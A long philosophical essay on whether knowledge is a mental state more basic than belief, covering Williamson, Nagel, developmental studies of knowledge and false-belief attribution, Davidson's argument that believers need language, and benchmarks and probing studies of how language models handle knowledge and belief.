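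One objection to treating knowledge as a mental state is that mental states ought to be inside the person who has them. When Lincoln was assassinated, citizens far from the theatre stopped knowing that he was President, though nothing in their heads had changed. Williamson replies that beliefs depend on a person's surroundings too. Imagine people who are internally just like us but live among animals of an unrelated species that look exactly like tigers. When they say "There are tigers", they express a belief about those animals, not tigers. So if dependence on the outside world disqualifies knowledge, it should disqualify many beliefs. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks mental states must be wholly internal. But Williamson acknowledges that one could coherently hold that surroundings help determine *what* someone believes, while the attitude of believing is still internal.

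Another objection is that people can usually tell what mental state they are in, whereas the citizens could not tell that they had stopped knowing. Williamson points out that people can be wrong about their other mental states too. A man may think he doesn't care who wins a match, then realize from his disappointment that he had been hoping the other side would win.

Turri disputes Williamson's claim about generality, arguing that a person can perceive that something is so without knowing it. Suppose a woman is looking at the rain but has strong, misleading evidence that she is hallucinating. She may no longer know that it is raining, but she seems to see that it is. Williamson answers that she sees the rain without seeing *that* it is raining, just as someone who has never heard of chess can watch a game without seeing that it is chess. This answer protects his claim, but it relies partly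 on using "sees that" only where the person knows, and a critic need not accept that usage.

### The burglar who searches all night

If belief always explains action as well as knowledge does, there seems to be little reason to count knowledge as a mental state in its own right. Williamson therefore looks for actions that knowledge explains better. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house for a diamond, at great risk of being caught. Williamson says we explain this better by saying that the burglar knew when he went in that there was a diamond in the house than by saying that he truly believed it. He might have believed it only because someone had told him that a diamond was under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. In that case he would probably have looked under the bed, found nothing and gone home. A burglar who knows there is a diamond in the house is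 more likely to keep searching.

Williamson gives a similar example about predicting whether a visitor will be offended when you do not answer the door. The prediction should depend on whether he knows you are in, because if he only believes it, he may decide from the silence that he was wrong.

Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, defends these examples against three replies. P.D. Magnus and Jonathan Cohen propose that the burglar persists because he has a belief that will survive scrutiny. Logins answers that having such a belief is either mere stubbornness, which many people who know things lack, or knowledge described in other words. Nagel adds that it explains little to say that someone persists because he has the kind of belief that persists.

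Bernard Molyneux changes the story so that someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows it is there, but he still searches all night, so an explanation that appeals to knowledge seems too narrow. Logins replies that knowledge has to explain only some actions, not every similar one.

Jens Kipper points out that a burglar's searching a house all night for a diamond correlates more closely with his believing all night that it is there than with his knowing it, whether at the start or throughout, because knowledge is easier to lose than belief. Logins objects that a state can accompany an action without causing it, as when someone digests lunch during an afternoon walk. But the burglar's belief at three in the morning is surely part of why he is still searching then, whereas digesting lunch is not why someone keeps walking. Logins makes a better point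 when he notes that Williamson asked which features of the situation *when the burglar entered* led to the long search, and Kipper's answer includes what happened later.

I think the example shows less than Williamson wants. His two burglars differ in more than whether they know. One has no reason to think the diamond is in the house except his belief that it is under the bed, so he gives up when he doesn't find it there. A belief-first philosopher can therefore explain the difference by the burglars' other beliefs and what each of them finds.

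Williamson could reply that this works only for individual burglars. A true belief can fall short of knowledge in countless ways, and he expects that for any general substitute for knowledge, he could construct a case where it gives the wrong prediction. He may be right, and "he knew" would then be the best short explanation of why burglars persist. But a short explanation can be useful without naming a basic cause.

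### Belief as an attempt at knowledge

Williamson still holds that whoever knows something also believes it. He finds no clear counterexample in cases like the unconfident examinee, because it is unclear both whether she knows the answer and whether she believes it. But he rejects the idea that belief is a component of knowledge. Similarly, everything crimson is red, but people can learn what crimson is from samples without first learning what red is and then adding something.

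Williamson explains belief in terms of knowledge. To believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it. He considers defining belief as an attitude that one cannot tell apart from knowing, but rejects this for two reasons. First, a simple creature with no concept of knowledge could not tell its *desire* for food from knowledge that food is present, so the definition would wrongly count the desire as a belief. Second, someone who takes a leap of faith in God may be aware that she does not know that God exists, but still believe it. She relies on God's existence when deciding what to do, as people rely on what they know, whereas the hungry creature does not rely on there being food. Williamson concludes that belief aims at knowledge and that mere belief is "a kind of botched knowing".

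This account fits animals well, since a creature can treat something as it treats what it knows without having a concept of knowledge. But the account seems to depend mostly on the idea of relying on something when deciding what to do. A belief-first philosopher could say that this reliance is belief, and that people rely on what they know because knowing involves believing. To answer this, Williamson must also claim that any belief that falls short of knowledge is defective, even if it is true. The burglar with the lucky true belief makes that plausible, but a claim about how belief ought to be is not obviously a claim about what belief is.

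Williamson's account of believing as, roughly, treating something as known is also in slight tension with the thesis that knowing entails believing. He accepts that someone can know something while, in a sense, treating it as if she did not know it. On his account, she seems to know it without fully believing it. Because the account is only rough, he can call her an untypical believer, but a stricter version would make it hard to maintain that knowing entails believing.

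### Nagel's bridge from psychology

In 2000, Williamson mentioned child development only in a footnote. He wrote that the evidence, if anything, suggested that children acquire the concept of knowledge before the concept of belief, but that its bearing on analysis depended on "subtle issues in the theory of concepts". Nagel gave the evidence much more weight. She noticed that psychologists routinely list knowledge among the mental states while most philosophers leave it out, and argued that the philosophers are wrong.

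1. People attribute knowledge as a single state, without first attributing a belief and then checking that it is true and well founded.
2. The capacity to attribute belief comes later and builds on the capacity to attribute knowledge.
3. By attributing knowledge, people explain and predict what others do, and they do it well.
4. Mental states are the states that really explain what intelligent agents do.
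5. If a simple way of explaining action works well, we should accept that the states it mentions are real, unless a better explanation is available.
6. So knowledge is a mental state in its own right, not a compound of belief and non-mental conditions.

Some of her evidence for the first two premises comes from a 1986 experiment by Jürgen Hogrefe, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Pairs of children looked at a domino box with dominoes inside. One child left, and the other watched somebody replace the dominoes with something else. The experimenter asked the child who stayed whether the absent child knew what was in the box now, and what the absent child would say was in it.

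| Age | Right about whether he knows | Right about what he will say |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 6% |
| 4 | 81% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 76% |

The gap at four is large, but the question about knowledge had only two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. The three-year-olds did worse than that. Nagel cites this concern and refers readers to Wellman and Liu's meta-analysis, which found the same order across many studies.

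Rose, in *belief is prior to knowledge*, reviewed the psychological evidence and concluded instead that the concept of belief comes first. Butterfill (2013), in *What Does Knowledge Explain?*, grants that knowledge may be a mental state but thinks Nagel chose her developmental evidence selectively. According to Logins, Aidan McGlynn finds it odd that Nagel says young children who pass one kind of test really attribute knowledge, but explains infants' success on nonverbal false-belief tests by something much simpler.

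In a later article (2017), Nagel argued that the difference in treatment is justified. When an infant sees someone looking at a toy, the toy itself determines what that person knows, but nothing in the scene determines what a mistaken person believes in the same way. This is a reason to expect belief to be harder to attribute, though it does not show that the infants who pass are doing something simpler.

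Nagel's case also relied on the finding that apes consistently fail false-belief tests, which was a fair summary of the evidence in 2011 but no longer is. In his 2022 essay, Williamson also says that nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief. He interprets the macaques' reaction to the fruit that left its box and came back as sensitivity to a Gettier-like case, but the later finding about unseen changes of shape makes that reading doubtful. The first premise is better supported than the second, since adults judge what someone knows at least as fast as what they think.

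### Gerken's objection

In *Representation and misrepresentation of knowledge*, Gerken accepts that people represent knowledge more readily than belief but denies that this is evidence of which is more fundamental. People recognise water before hydrogen, though hydrogen is more basic. He calls the assumption that what people recognise first must be more basic the "representation-representandum fallacy" ("representandum" is Latin for the thing represented). He does not accuse Phillips and colleagues of this fallacy, but he thinks their title, *Knowledge before belief*, might encourage it.

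He also suggests why representing knowledge might come first even if knowledge itself is complicated. Attributing knowledge takes less mental effort than attributing false belief, and is usually accurate enough. But ways of thinking that save effort tend to produce systematic errors, and Gerken cites evidence of several such biases in judgements about who knows what.

At the end of her article, Nagel admits that someone might accept everything she says about how people attribute knowledge and still ask whether knowledge really explains what people do. She answers that explaining actions by belief instead does not automatically improve our explanations. If we consider all the ways Janet might be wrong about her phone, we have more possibilities to think about and often make a worse prediction. We could also raise similar doubts about whether she believes the phone is in her bag. These are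 good reasons to keep attributing knowledge in daily life, but they don't settle whether the state we attribute includes belief.

*Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* tries to show that knowledge is, at least sometimes, a mental state, using a principle that lets us infer this from the fact that the brain treats it as one. Any such principle has to explain why the inference is sound for knowledge when it fails for other things.

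### A test case from naive physics

Nagel's own article contains a case where the argument above fails, though she uses the case for a different purpose. People tend to see a thrown ball as carried along by an inner force, or "impetus", whether or not they have studied physics. Their expectations are good enough for many everyday purposes. But if we replace "knowledge" with "impetus" and "action" with "motion" in the argument, it implies that balls contain impetus, which they do not.

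Nagel uses the idea of impetus to explain why philosophers feel that mental states must be inside the agent. When people predict where a ball will go, they take account of gravity without noticing, then experience the result as something in the ball. She suggests that people likewise work out what Janet knows from Janet's relation to her surroundings, then experience the result as something in Janet's head. Nagel would therefore say that we should trust the calculations and not the feeling about where the state is. But this means that people can use a notion successfully and still be badly wrong about what it stands for, and they might be just as wrong to treat knowledge as a single state.

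The cases differ mainly in the fifth premise, because physicists have a better explanation of how balls move, whereas there is no agreed replacement for knowledge. Williamson (2022) makes a similar point. He says the psychological evidence does not by itself establish that knowledge is fundamental but does "hint in that direction", and he challenges opponents to produce a specific alternative. He suspects that many of the proposed alternatives implicitly rely on knowledge, for instance when theorists who work only with degrees of confidence describe people as "learning" new evidence.

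He thinks the hint is real because attributing knowledge is not an accident of human evolution. A creature that kept a separate map of the world for every other creature would soon be overwhelmed. It is far more efficient to keep one map, assume that others share it, and note the exceptions. Many other kinds of thinker would have reason to do the same.

But efficiency would explain equally well why creatures think this way if knowledge were not fundamental. Sailors navigate efficiently by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the earth, though no such sphere exists, and sailors on other planets might do the same. Even when a convenient notion picks out something real, as "water" does, its convenience doesn't show whether that thing has parts.

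The psychological evidence counts against one argument for the belief-first view. Nagel thinks many philosophers adopted that view because they assumed that people understand one another's actions by attributing beliefs. If people often attribute knowledge instead, that assumption is false and the view needs other support. The evidence bears more directly on the *concept* of knowledge than on knowledge itself, and Gerken objects only to drawing conclusions about knowledge itself from findings about the concept.

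### Does attributing belief depend on attributing knowledge?

Phillips and colleagues leave open whether the capacity to attribute belief depends on the capacity to attribute knowledge. Ninan, in *Knowing, Believing, and Acting as if You Know*, explores the idea that it does. This dependence would explain why nobody has found a creature that attributes belief but not knowledge, and why children do not attribute belief first. He admits that there are other explanations, though he expects them to be more complex. But the two capacities might be independent, with belief just harder to attribute, and that explanation seems quite simple.

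His proposal adapts Williamson's account of belief to the *attribution* of belief. Suppose Maxi doesn't notice that his chocolate has been moved from the drawer to the cupboard. A child represents him as believing that it is in the drawer by representing him as disposed to act as he normally would if he knew it was there. A child who could not represent knowledge could not do this. The child must also think about a situation that is not actual, which could explain why success on false-belief tasks seems to correlate with skill at reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different.

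Ninan's proposal allows for knowledge without belief. On this account, the unconfident examinee knows the date but is not disposed to act as people normally do when they know something, so observers can credit her with knowledge and deny that she believes it. In her commentary on Phillips and colleagues, Nagel maintains that knowledge entails belief and treats such denials as errors. On her view, the examinee does have the belief, but people detect her knowledge more easily than her belief.

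Nagel also thinks that attributing belief depends on attributing knowledge, but for a different reason. When Sally comes back for her chocolate, it is logically possible that she thinks it is in the box, or that it has vanished. Observers conclude that she thinks it is in the basket because she would know it was there if nothing unusual had happened. On this account, observers use their sense of how people ordinarily come to know things to narrow down what a mistaken person might believe. The account could extend to someone who has been told a lie, since people also learn from honest speakers.

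A child who could attribute beliefs but not knowledge would be a counterexample to both proposals. The closest case so far is American children's early success on the "diverse beliefs" task, but they may succeed by repeating what the experimenter has said. If they still passed the belief task before the knowledge task when they had to work out the answer themselves, Ninan and Nagel would need to explain why. If they did not, the result would fit equally well with belief depending on knowledge and with belief being harder to attribute. Training might distinguish these possibilities. If belief depends on knowledge in the way Ninan suggests, teaching children who fail both tasks to recognise when someone knows something should also help them attribute beliefs.

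## Whether a believer must understand what belief is

An ape that cannot attribute beliefs to others can presumably still have beliefs of its own, but the philosopher Donald Davidson denied this. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that a creature needs the concept of belief to have beliefs, and needs language to have that concept. If he was right, experiments on what apes and children attribute to others also bear on whether they have beliefs themselves.

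### The argument from surprise

Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin, and is surprised. A loud noise might startle a creature with no beliefs, but this kind of surprise involves noticing a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He comes to think that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

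1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many others.
2. A creature with that many beliefs must be capable of surprise.
3. To be surprised is to realise that something one believed was false.
4. Realising this requires the concept of belief.
5. So any creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
6. The concept of belief requires the idea of how things really are, whatever anyone thinks, and only communication in language provides that idea.
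7. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson supports the first step with an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He finds it hard to make sense of the question. He doubts that the dog can think of something as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn.

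Davidson was less sure of step 6 and admitted he did not know how to prove it. He offered an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance, because judging distance takes a second viewpoint. He thought two speakers discussing the same object give each other that second viewpoint.

If a believer must understand what belief is, a chimpanzee that goes back to the left-hand box after somebody has moved the banana would not believe that the banana is there. If failing the Sally task shows that a three-year-old lacks the concept of belief, she would have no beliefs either, even when she says she thinks the ball is under the bed.

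The argument would also undermine the claim that apes attribute knowledge but not belief. A chimpanzee that takes its rival to know where the fruit is seems to believe something about its rival. If having a belief requires the concept of belief, no creature could attribute knowledge in this way without that concept. Defenders of the claim would have to say that the chimpanzee represents its rival's knowledge without believing anything.

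Davidson accepted that people predict what animals will do by crediting them with beliefs, and often have no better method. But he pointed out that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to hit an aeroplane. That person could have good reason to believe the missile had this desire and still be wrong.

### Which step to reject

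Malcolm rejects step 5. In his view, the dog believes that the cat went up the oak but does not have the *thought* that it did, because having a thought requires being aware of one's own awareness. He thinks only having a thought, in this sense, requires language.

Donald Weiss instead rejects the need for language. He imagines Arthur, an intelligent alien resembling a dog, who hatches on Earth and grows up alone. Arthur tries to hammer out a piece of heated metal and fails. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss concludes that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson replied that Arthur would have reflective thoughts if he were surprised, but that Weiss, in describing the scene, assumes what he needs to show.

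Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that none of these meanings makes Davidson's whole argument work.

| What the concept of belief involves | Must every believer have it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding false belief well enough to pass the usual test | No, because two- and three-year-olds plainly have beliefs | Not if infants pass nonverbal versions |
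| Understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Perhaps | No, because infants and monkeys can be surprised |
| Attributing some state with content to others | Perhaps | No, because primates track what others see and know |
| Attributing beliefs in particular, though not necessarily false ones | Davidson gives no good reason to think so | Unclear |

She thinks the argument seems convincing because readers switch between a weak and a strong sense of having the concept of belief. It is plausible that every believer has the concept in the weak sense, and that having it in the strong sense requires language, but these two claims do not show that every believer has language.

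Roskies's evidence about surprise comes largely from looking times. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a toy going behind a screen, followed by a second toy. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy. Roskies argues that they must have compared what they expected with what they saw and accepted what they saw, and that this amounts to recognising that beliefs can differ from reality.

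Davidson could accept the infants' looking times but deny that they show surprise in his sense, which requires the idea that an earlier belief was false. A satellite navigation unit compares its estimated position with a new signal and corrects the estimate, but it does not need the idea that the old estimate was false. Infants might likewise replace one representation with another without thinking about either.

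But the more Davidson requires for surprise, the less reason there is to accept step 2. He says that surprise requires more than changing one's mind. A chimpanzee that finds the left-hand box empty can stop expecting the banana there and try the other box without considering that it had been wrong. This seems enough for it to have had a false belief. Davidson might answer that nothing counts as a mistake for a creature with no idea of mistakes. However, the chimpanzee was relying on the banana being in an empty box, and that is a mistake whether or not the chimpanzee can recognise it as one. Step 2 therefore looks like the weakest part of the argument.

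Roskies also points out that being able to have beliefs about one's beliefs seems to presuppose being able to have beliefs. Davidson can reply that the two abilities develop together as a child learns to talk. That is possible, but it would make it hard to say when a child first believes anything.

*Awareness of belief*, by Butterfill, raises the related question of whether being aware of beliefs requires understanding that they can be false. Davidson would say that it does. On his view, if Tom thinks it is not raining and is aware that Molly thinks it is, Tom must understand that one of them is wrong. Children who pass the "diverse beliefs" task but fail the Sally task might be counterexamples. They can report a belief that differs from their own guess, but may not yet understand that anyone has to be wrong.

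### The KaBLE benchmark

Language models are the opposite case to apes, because they readily answer questions about what people believe, but it is controversial whether they believe anything themselves. The main test of how they handle the difference between knowledge and belief is KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), which Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025.

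KaBLE starts from 1,000 sentences about subjects such as history, medicine and mathematics. Half are true, and the researchers made the other half false by changing a detail. They put each sentence into 13 tasks, which gives 13,000 questions. Some tasks are about whether the sentence is true, either on its own or after a speaker claims to know or believe it. Others are about whether the speaker believes it, whether a person called James or Mary believes it, or what follows if James knows that Mary knows it.

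*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a test of 24 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The models did worst when a user stated a false belief and asked whether the user held it. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

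The models did much better with other people's false beliefs than with the user's. The newer models (GPT-4o and later) averaged 95% accuracy on the false beliefs of James or Mary, but only 62.6% on the user's. In the preprint, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), the averages across 15 models were 80.7% and 54.4%. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), accuracy about James and Mary was 15.5% lower for false beliefs than for true ones in the older models, but only 1.6% lower in the newer ones. The gap for the user's beliefs fell only slightly, from 38.6% to 34.3%.

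Suzgun and colleagues also conclude that most of the models only weakly grasp that knowledge requires truth. When a user claimed to know something false, the models rarely pointed out that nobody can know a falsehood. Some of the models' explanations relied on this principle, while others treated what James or Mary knew as irrelevant.

The questions with false claims to knowledge are weak evidence for this conclusion, because they have no single right answer. If a speaker says he knows something false, a listener can reject the claim or reason about what would follow if it were correct. The questions about James knowing that Mary knows something are a better test, because if James does know this, what Mary knows must be true. Gemini 2 Flash did well on these questions, but several other models did poorly.

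### Checking the fact instead of answering the question

A model that correctly attributes false beliefs to Mary but not to the user probably does not lack the idea that beliefs can be false. People seldom say they believe something and then immediately ask whether they believe it, so a model might treat the first-person question as a request to check the claim. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question became "Do I *really* believe" it, which supports this reading because "really" often invites doubt in ordinary conversation.

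Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, using ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download), including four versions of Qwen 3.5 released in 2026. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones, and with "vaguely remember" it was 50 points lower. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims, as one would expect if the models were judging the claim, since it makes sense to doubt something false.

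In a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true in about 43% of responses. When the claim was false, they were right in 25% of these responses and 76% of the others. The researchers then added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about false claims.

| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
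|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can report a user's false belief but often answer a different question. This is plausible, but "yes" is the right answer to every question in the task, so anything that makes a model say "yes" more often will raise its score. They ruled out this explanation only in a separate experiment, where they reduced the weight that models gave to the words of the claim while answering. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy about users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80% when the question was whether the false claim was true, to which the right answer is "no". The other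 nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. Nguyen and Salim also suggest asking questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would be a simple further check.

They did not test closed frontier models, so their results leave open whether the strongest systems of 2026 make the same mistake.

### Working out what someone believes

KaBLE tells the model what Mary believes, so a model can pass by repeating it, much as a child can in the "diverse beliefs" task. Other tests require the model to work out a belief from what someone has seen. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a model reads about two painters who use different colours. A character can see only one of the painters, and the model has to infer which colour the character has reason to believe was used. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, partly because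 they tended to pick the colour mentioned last. Three with about 7 billion succeeded whatever the order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

A larger set of tests uses stories that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), which tested GPT-3. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The story ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and researchers measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to "garage" or "fridge" as the next word. In the true-belief versions, David is there when Marta moves the wine.

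Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 192 versions of these stories to 17 open-weight models. Larger models did better when David was mistaken but worse when he had seen everything. Much of this is because the word "thinks" made models more likely to choose the original location whether or not David had seen the move, which helped in the false-belief stories and hurt in the others.

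Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models have picked up a pattern in ordinary English. People usually say that someone "thinks" something when it may be false, and "knows" it when it is true. This suggestion resembles the pragmatic explanation of why four- and five-year-olds pass false-belief questions but fail true-belief ones. They contrast the models with younger children, who find false belief harder, but the models seem more like the four- and five-year-olds. The suggestion also means that a good score on the false-belief stories alone is weak evidence that a model tracks what David has seen.

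### Does knowledge come first in models?

Researchers can use language models to study the order in which these abilities appear, because some developers release copies saved at different points in training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the same stories with two families of models, Olmo2 and Pythia. The Pythia models, which were trained on much less text, stayed at chance whatever their size. Only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved, and they did so late in the main stage of training. Even then, they were right about mistaken characters only when the story ended with "thinks". Training after the main stage helped the largest model with the other ending.

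That model generally learned to report where the object was at the start and end of the story before it learned to handle false belief. This order differs from the one Phillips and colleagues describe, despite a slight resemblance, because a model that completes "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" is reporting a fact about the scene without attributing knowledge of it to anyone.

Another of their tests comes closer to testing whether a model attributes knowledge, because it asks about the character who moved the object and so must know where it is. A model that attributed knowledge before belief should do well on it. But when the story ended "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the largest Olmo2 model favoured the garage, although Marta had just put the wine in the fridge. It made this mistake more often when David had a false belief, as if it had confused the two characters. The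 test is also a poor measure of attributing knowledge because the sentence says "thinks" rather than "knows".

A direct test would use stories that leave out where the object is. Marta might look into a drawer while David waits outside, and the model would have to say whom to ask about what is in the drawer. If models could answer such questions earlier in training, or at a smaller size, than they could handle both false-belief and true-belief stories, the order would resemble the one researchers report in children. This result would still need careful interpretation, because a model might learn about knowledge first simply because English texts contain more about it.

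### What passing would show on Davidson's view

If Davidson was right, a model without the concept of belief has no beliefs, however much it says about the world. Models' errors about users' false beliefs on the KaBLE benchmark do not show that any model lacks this concept. The same models handle other people's false beliefs much better, and changing the instruction seems to remove many of the errors.

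Davidson also thought that having the concept of belief involves having beliefs about beliefs, so on his view a model that had the concept would be a believer. But passing a test shows that a model has the concept only if the model could not have passed in some simpler way, such as by repeating what the question says or by treating the word "thinks" as a sign of error.

Most of these tests also ask what James, David or the user believes, whereas Davidson's argument is about recognising one's own mistakes, as his surprised man does. A closer test would check whether a model can tell its own mistakes from changes in the world. If it has said that there is a coin in a pocket and then learns that the pocket is empty, it should respond differently depending on whether somebody took the coin or the coin was never there. Even a model that passed might only have learned from human writing how people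 talk about their mistakes, without having believed that the coin was there.

Fluent English would also not be enough to meet Davidson's condition about language, which requires communicating with others about a shared world. In "Rational Animals" he declined to say whether a computer could do this and have thoughts. If step 2 of his argument fails, as it seems to, a model could fail all of these tests and still have beliefs, just as a chimpanzee could.

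## What it takes to credit a language model with knowledge or belief

Suppose a user asks a language model where the Koraku-en garden is, and the model answers "Okayama". The answer is true, which meets one condition of the traditional analysis of knowledge. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the model also believes its answer and has good enough grounds for it, as the analysis requires.

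A single correct answer cannot settle whether a language model knows or believes something. A model might correctly say that Koraku-en is in Okayama, but when a visitor asks for directions there, send her to Koishikawa Korakuen, a garden in Tokyo.

### Definitions of knowledge for machines

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five definitions of knowledge from epistemology into conditions that researchers could check on a language model. In the formulas below, M is the model, p and q are propositions, ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

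| State | It holds if and only if | What it takes in the case of the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | M assigns p high confidence | M favours "Okayama" over rivals such as "Tokyo" |
| Belief⁺ | M believes p ∧ M believes every q such that p ⇒ q ∧ M believes no q such that q ⇒ ¬p | M also accepts that the garden is in Japan, and accepts nothing that would put it in Tokyo |
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | p is true ∧ M believes⁺ p | As for belief⁺, since the garden is in Okayama |
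| j-knowledge (justified) | p is true ∧ M believes p ∧ M, or its inference to p, is partly interpretable | Somebody can trace the answer to a training text or to sound reasoning |
| g-knowledge (primitive) | p is in M's knowledge bank | M has a store of known facts that includes this one |
| v-knowledge (virtue) | p is true ∧ M believes p ∧ only truthfulness motivates the cause of M's belief | M answers "Okayama" because it aims at the truth, and not to please the user |
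| p-knowledge (predictive) | M probably tb-knows p ∧ M probably tb-knows q, where q is relevant and believing p implies believing q | M usually gets the directions right as well |

Fierro and colleagues take g-knowledge from Williamson, but their formula is the only one for knowledge in the table that does not require p to be true. If a model's knowledge bank contained the false claim that Koraku-en is in Tokyo, the model would "know" it by this formula, though Williamson would deny that it does. Applying the formula also requires finding the knowledge bank, and Fierro and colleagues knew of no one who had identified a separate component for knowledge inside a language model. If the bank is just whatever the model outputs, they recommend using another definition of knowledge.

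Fierro and colleagues tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers affirmed this and that platypuses have fur, but also included the claims that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Those two claims together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model lacks tb-knowledge of the fact. They credit it with j-knowledge, because it could produce a step-by-step explanation of why platypuses count as mammals, and with p-knowledge, because most mammals do not lay eggs.

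The verdict on tb-knowledge seems harsh. Many people would agree that mammals don't lay eggs and mean it as a generalisation with exceptions, as when they say that birds fly. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so by this standard they would know very little. The test supports crediting the model with thin belief, which requires only storing something as true. The test is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model can answer first and then write a sound explanation that played no part in producing the answer.

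A more promising test for knowledge rules out guesses. Fierro and colleagues cite a study by Eden Biran and colleagues that excluded facts a model could predict without using critical parts of the question. If a model says "Okayama" when asked where an unnamed famous Japanese garden is, it is only making a good guess, and its correct answer about Koraku-en may be the same guess.

Even measuring a model's confidence is hard. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street's argument that none of the three main methods is reliable. If researchers ask a model how confident it is, the reply depends partly on chance, because models generate text by sampling. If they ask the same question many times and count the answers, the result depends on settings the user controls. The third method reads confidence from the probability the model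 gives to its next words, but that probability applies to a particular wording, and the same claim can be worded in different ways. For example, "Okayama" and "the city across the river from Okayama Castle" can both be used to say where a garden is.

### What philosophers and computer scientists accept

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, 1 or 2 counts as disagreeing and 4 or 5 as agreeing.

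| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| j-knowledge | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| g-knowledge | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| v-knowledge | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| p-knowledge | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

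Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about language models because they define knowledge slightly differently. That can't be the whole explanation, since the virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers and tied for the most popular among computer scientists, with similar support in both groups. The groups may also disagree about what the models do. Most of the computer scientists reported understanding language models better than the philosophers did. The survey included only roughly fifty philosophers and forty computer scientists, so small differences mean little, and a survey of opinion is not evidence that models have knowledge or belief.

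### Representing a garden from text

All these definitions assume that a state inside a model can be about a garden. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that it can. They collect five conditions from rival theories of mental representation and claim that language models meet them all. An internal state must carry information about the world, help cause what the system does, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. It must also have a structure that mirrors what it represents and result from a process of selection. They count a model's training as selection.

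Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) used probes to study Llama-2 models, which had learned from text alone. A probe is a small separate program used to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The probes could predict roughly where in the world cities and landmarks are from the activations for their names. If such a probe put the garden Koraku-en in western Japan, the model would carry information about the garden's location. But that isn't enough for belief, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

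Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) also tested whether a model uses the information that probes find in it. They trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies partly on a collection of local rules rather than one consistent representation of the board. Still, it has an internal state that represents the position and guides its moves, which supports crediting it with thin belief about the board. This arguably supports crediting it with knowledge too, because the state is nearly always right, and not by accident.

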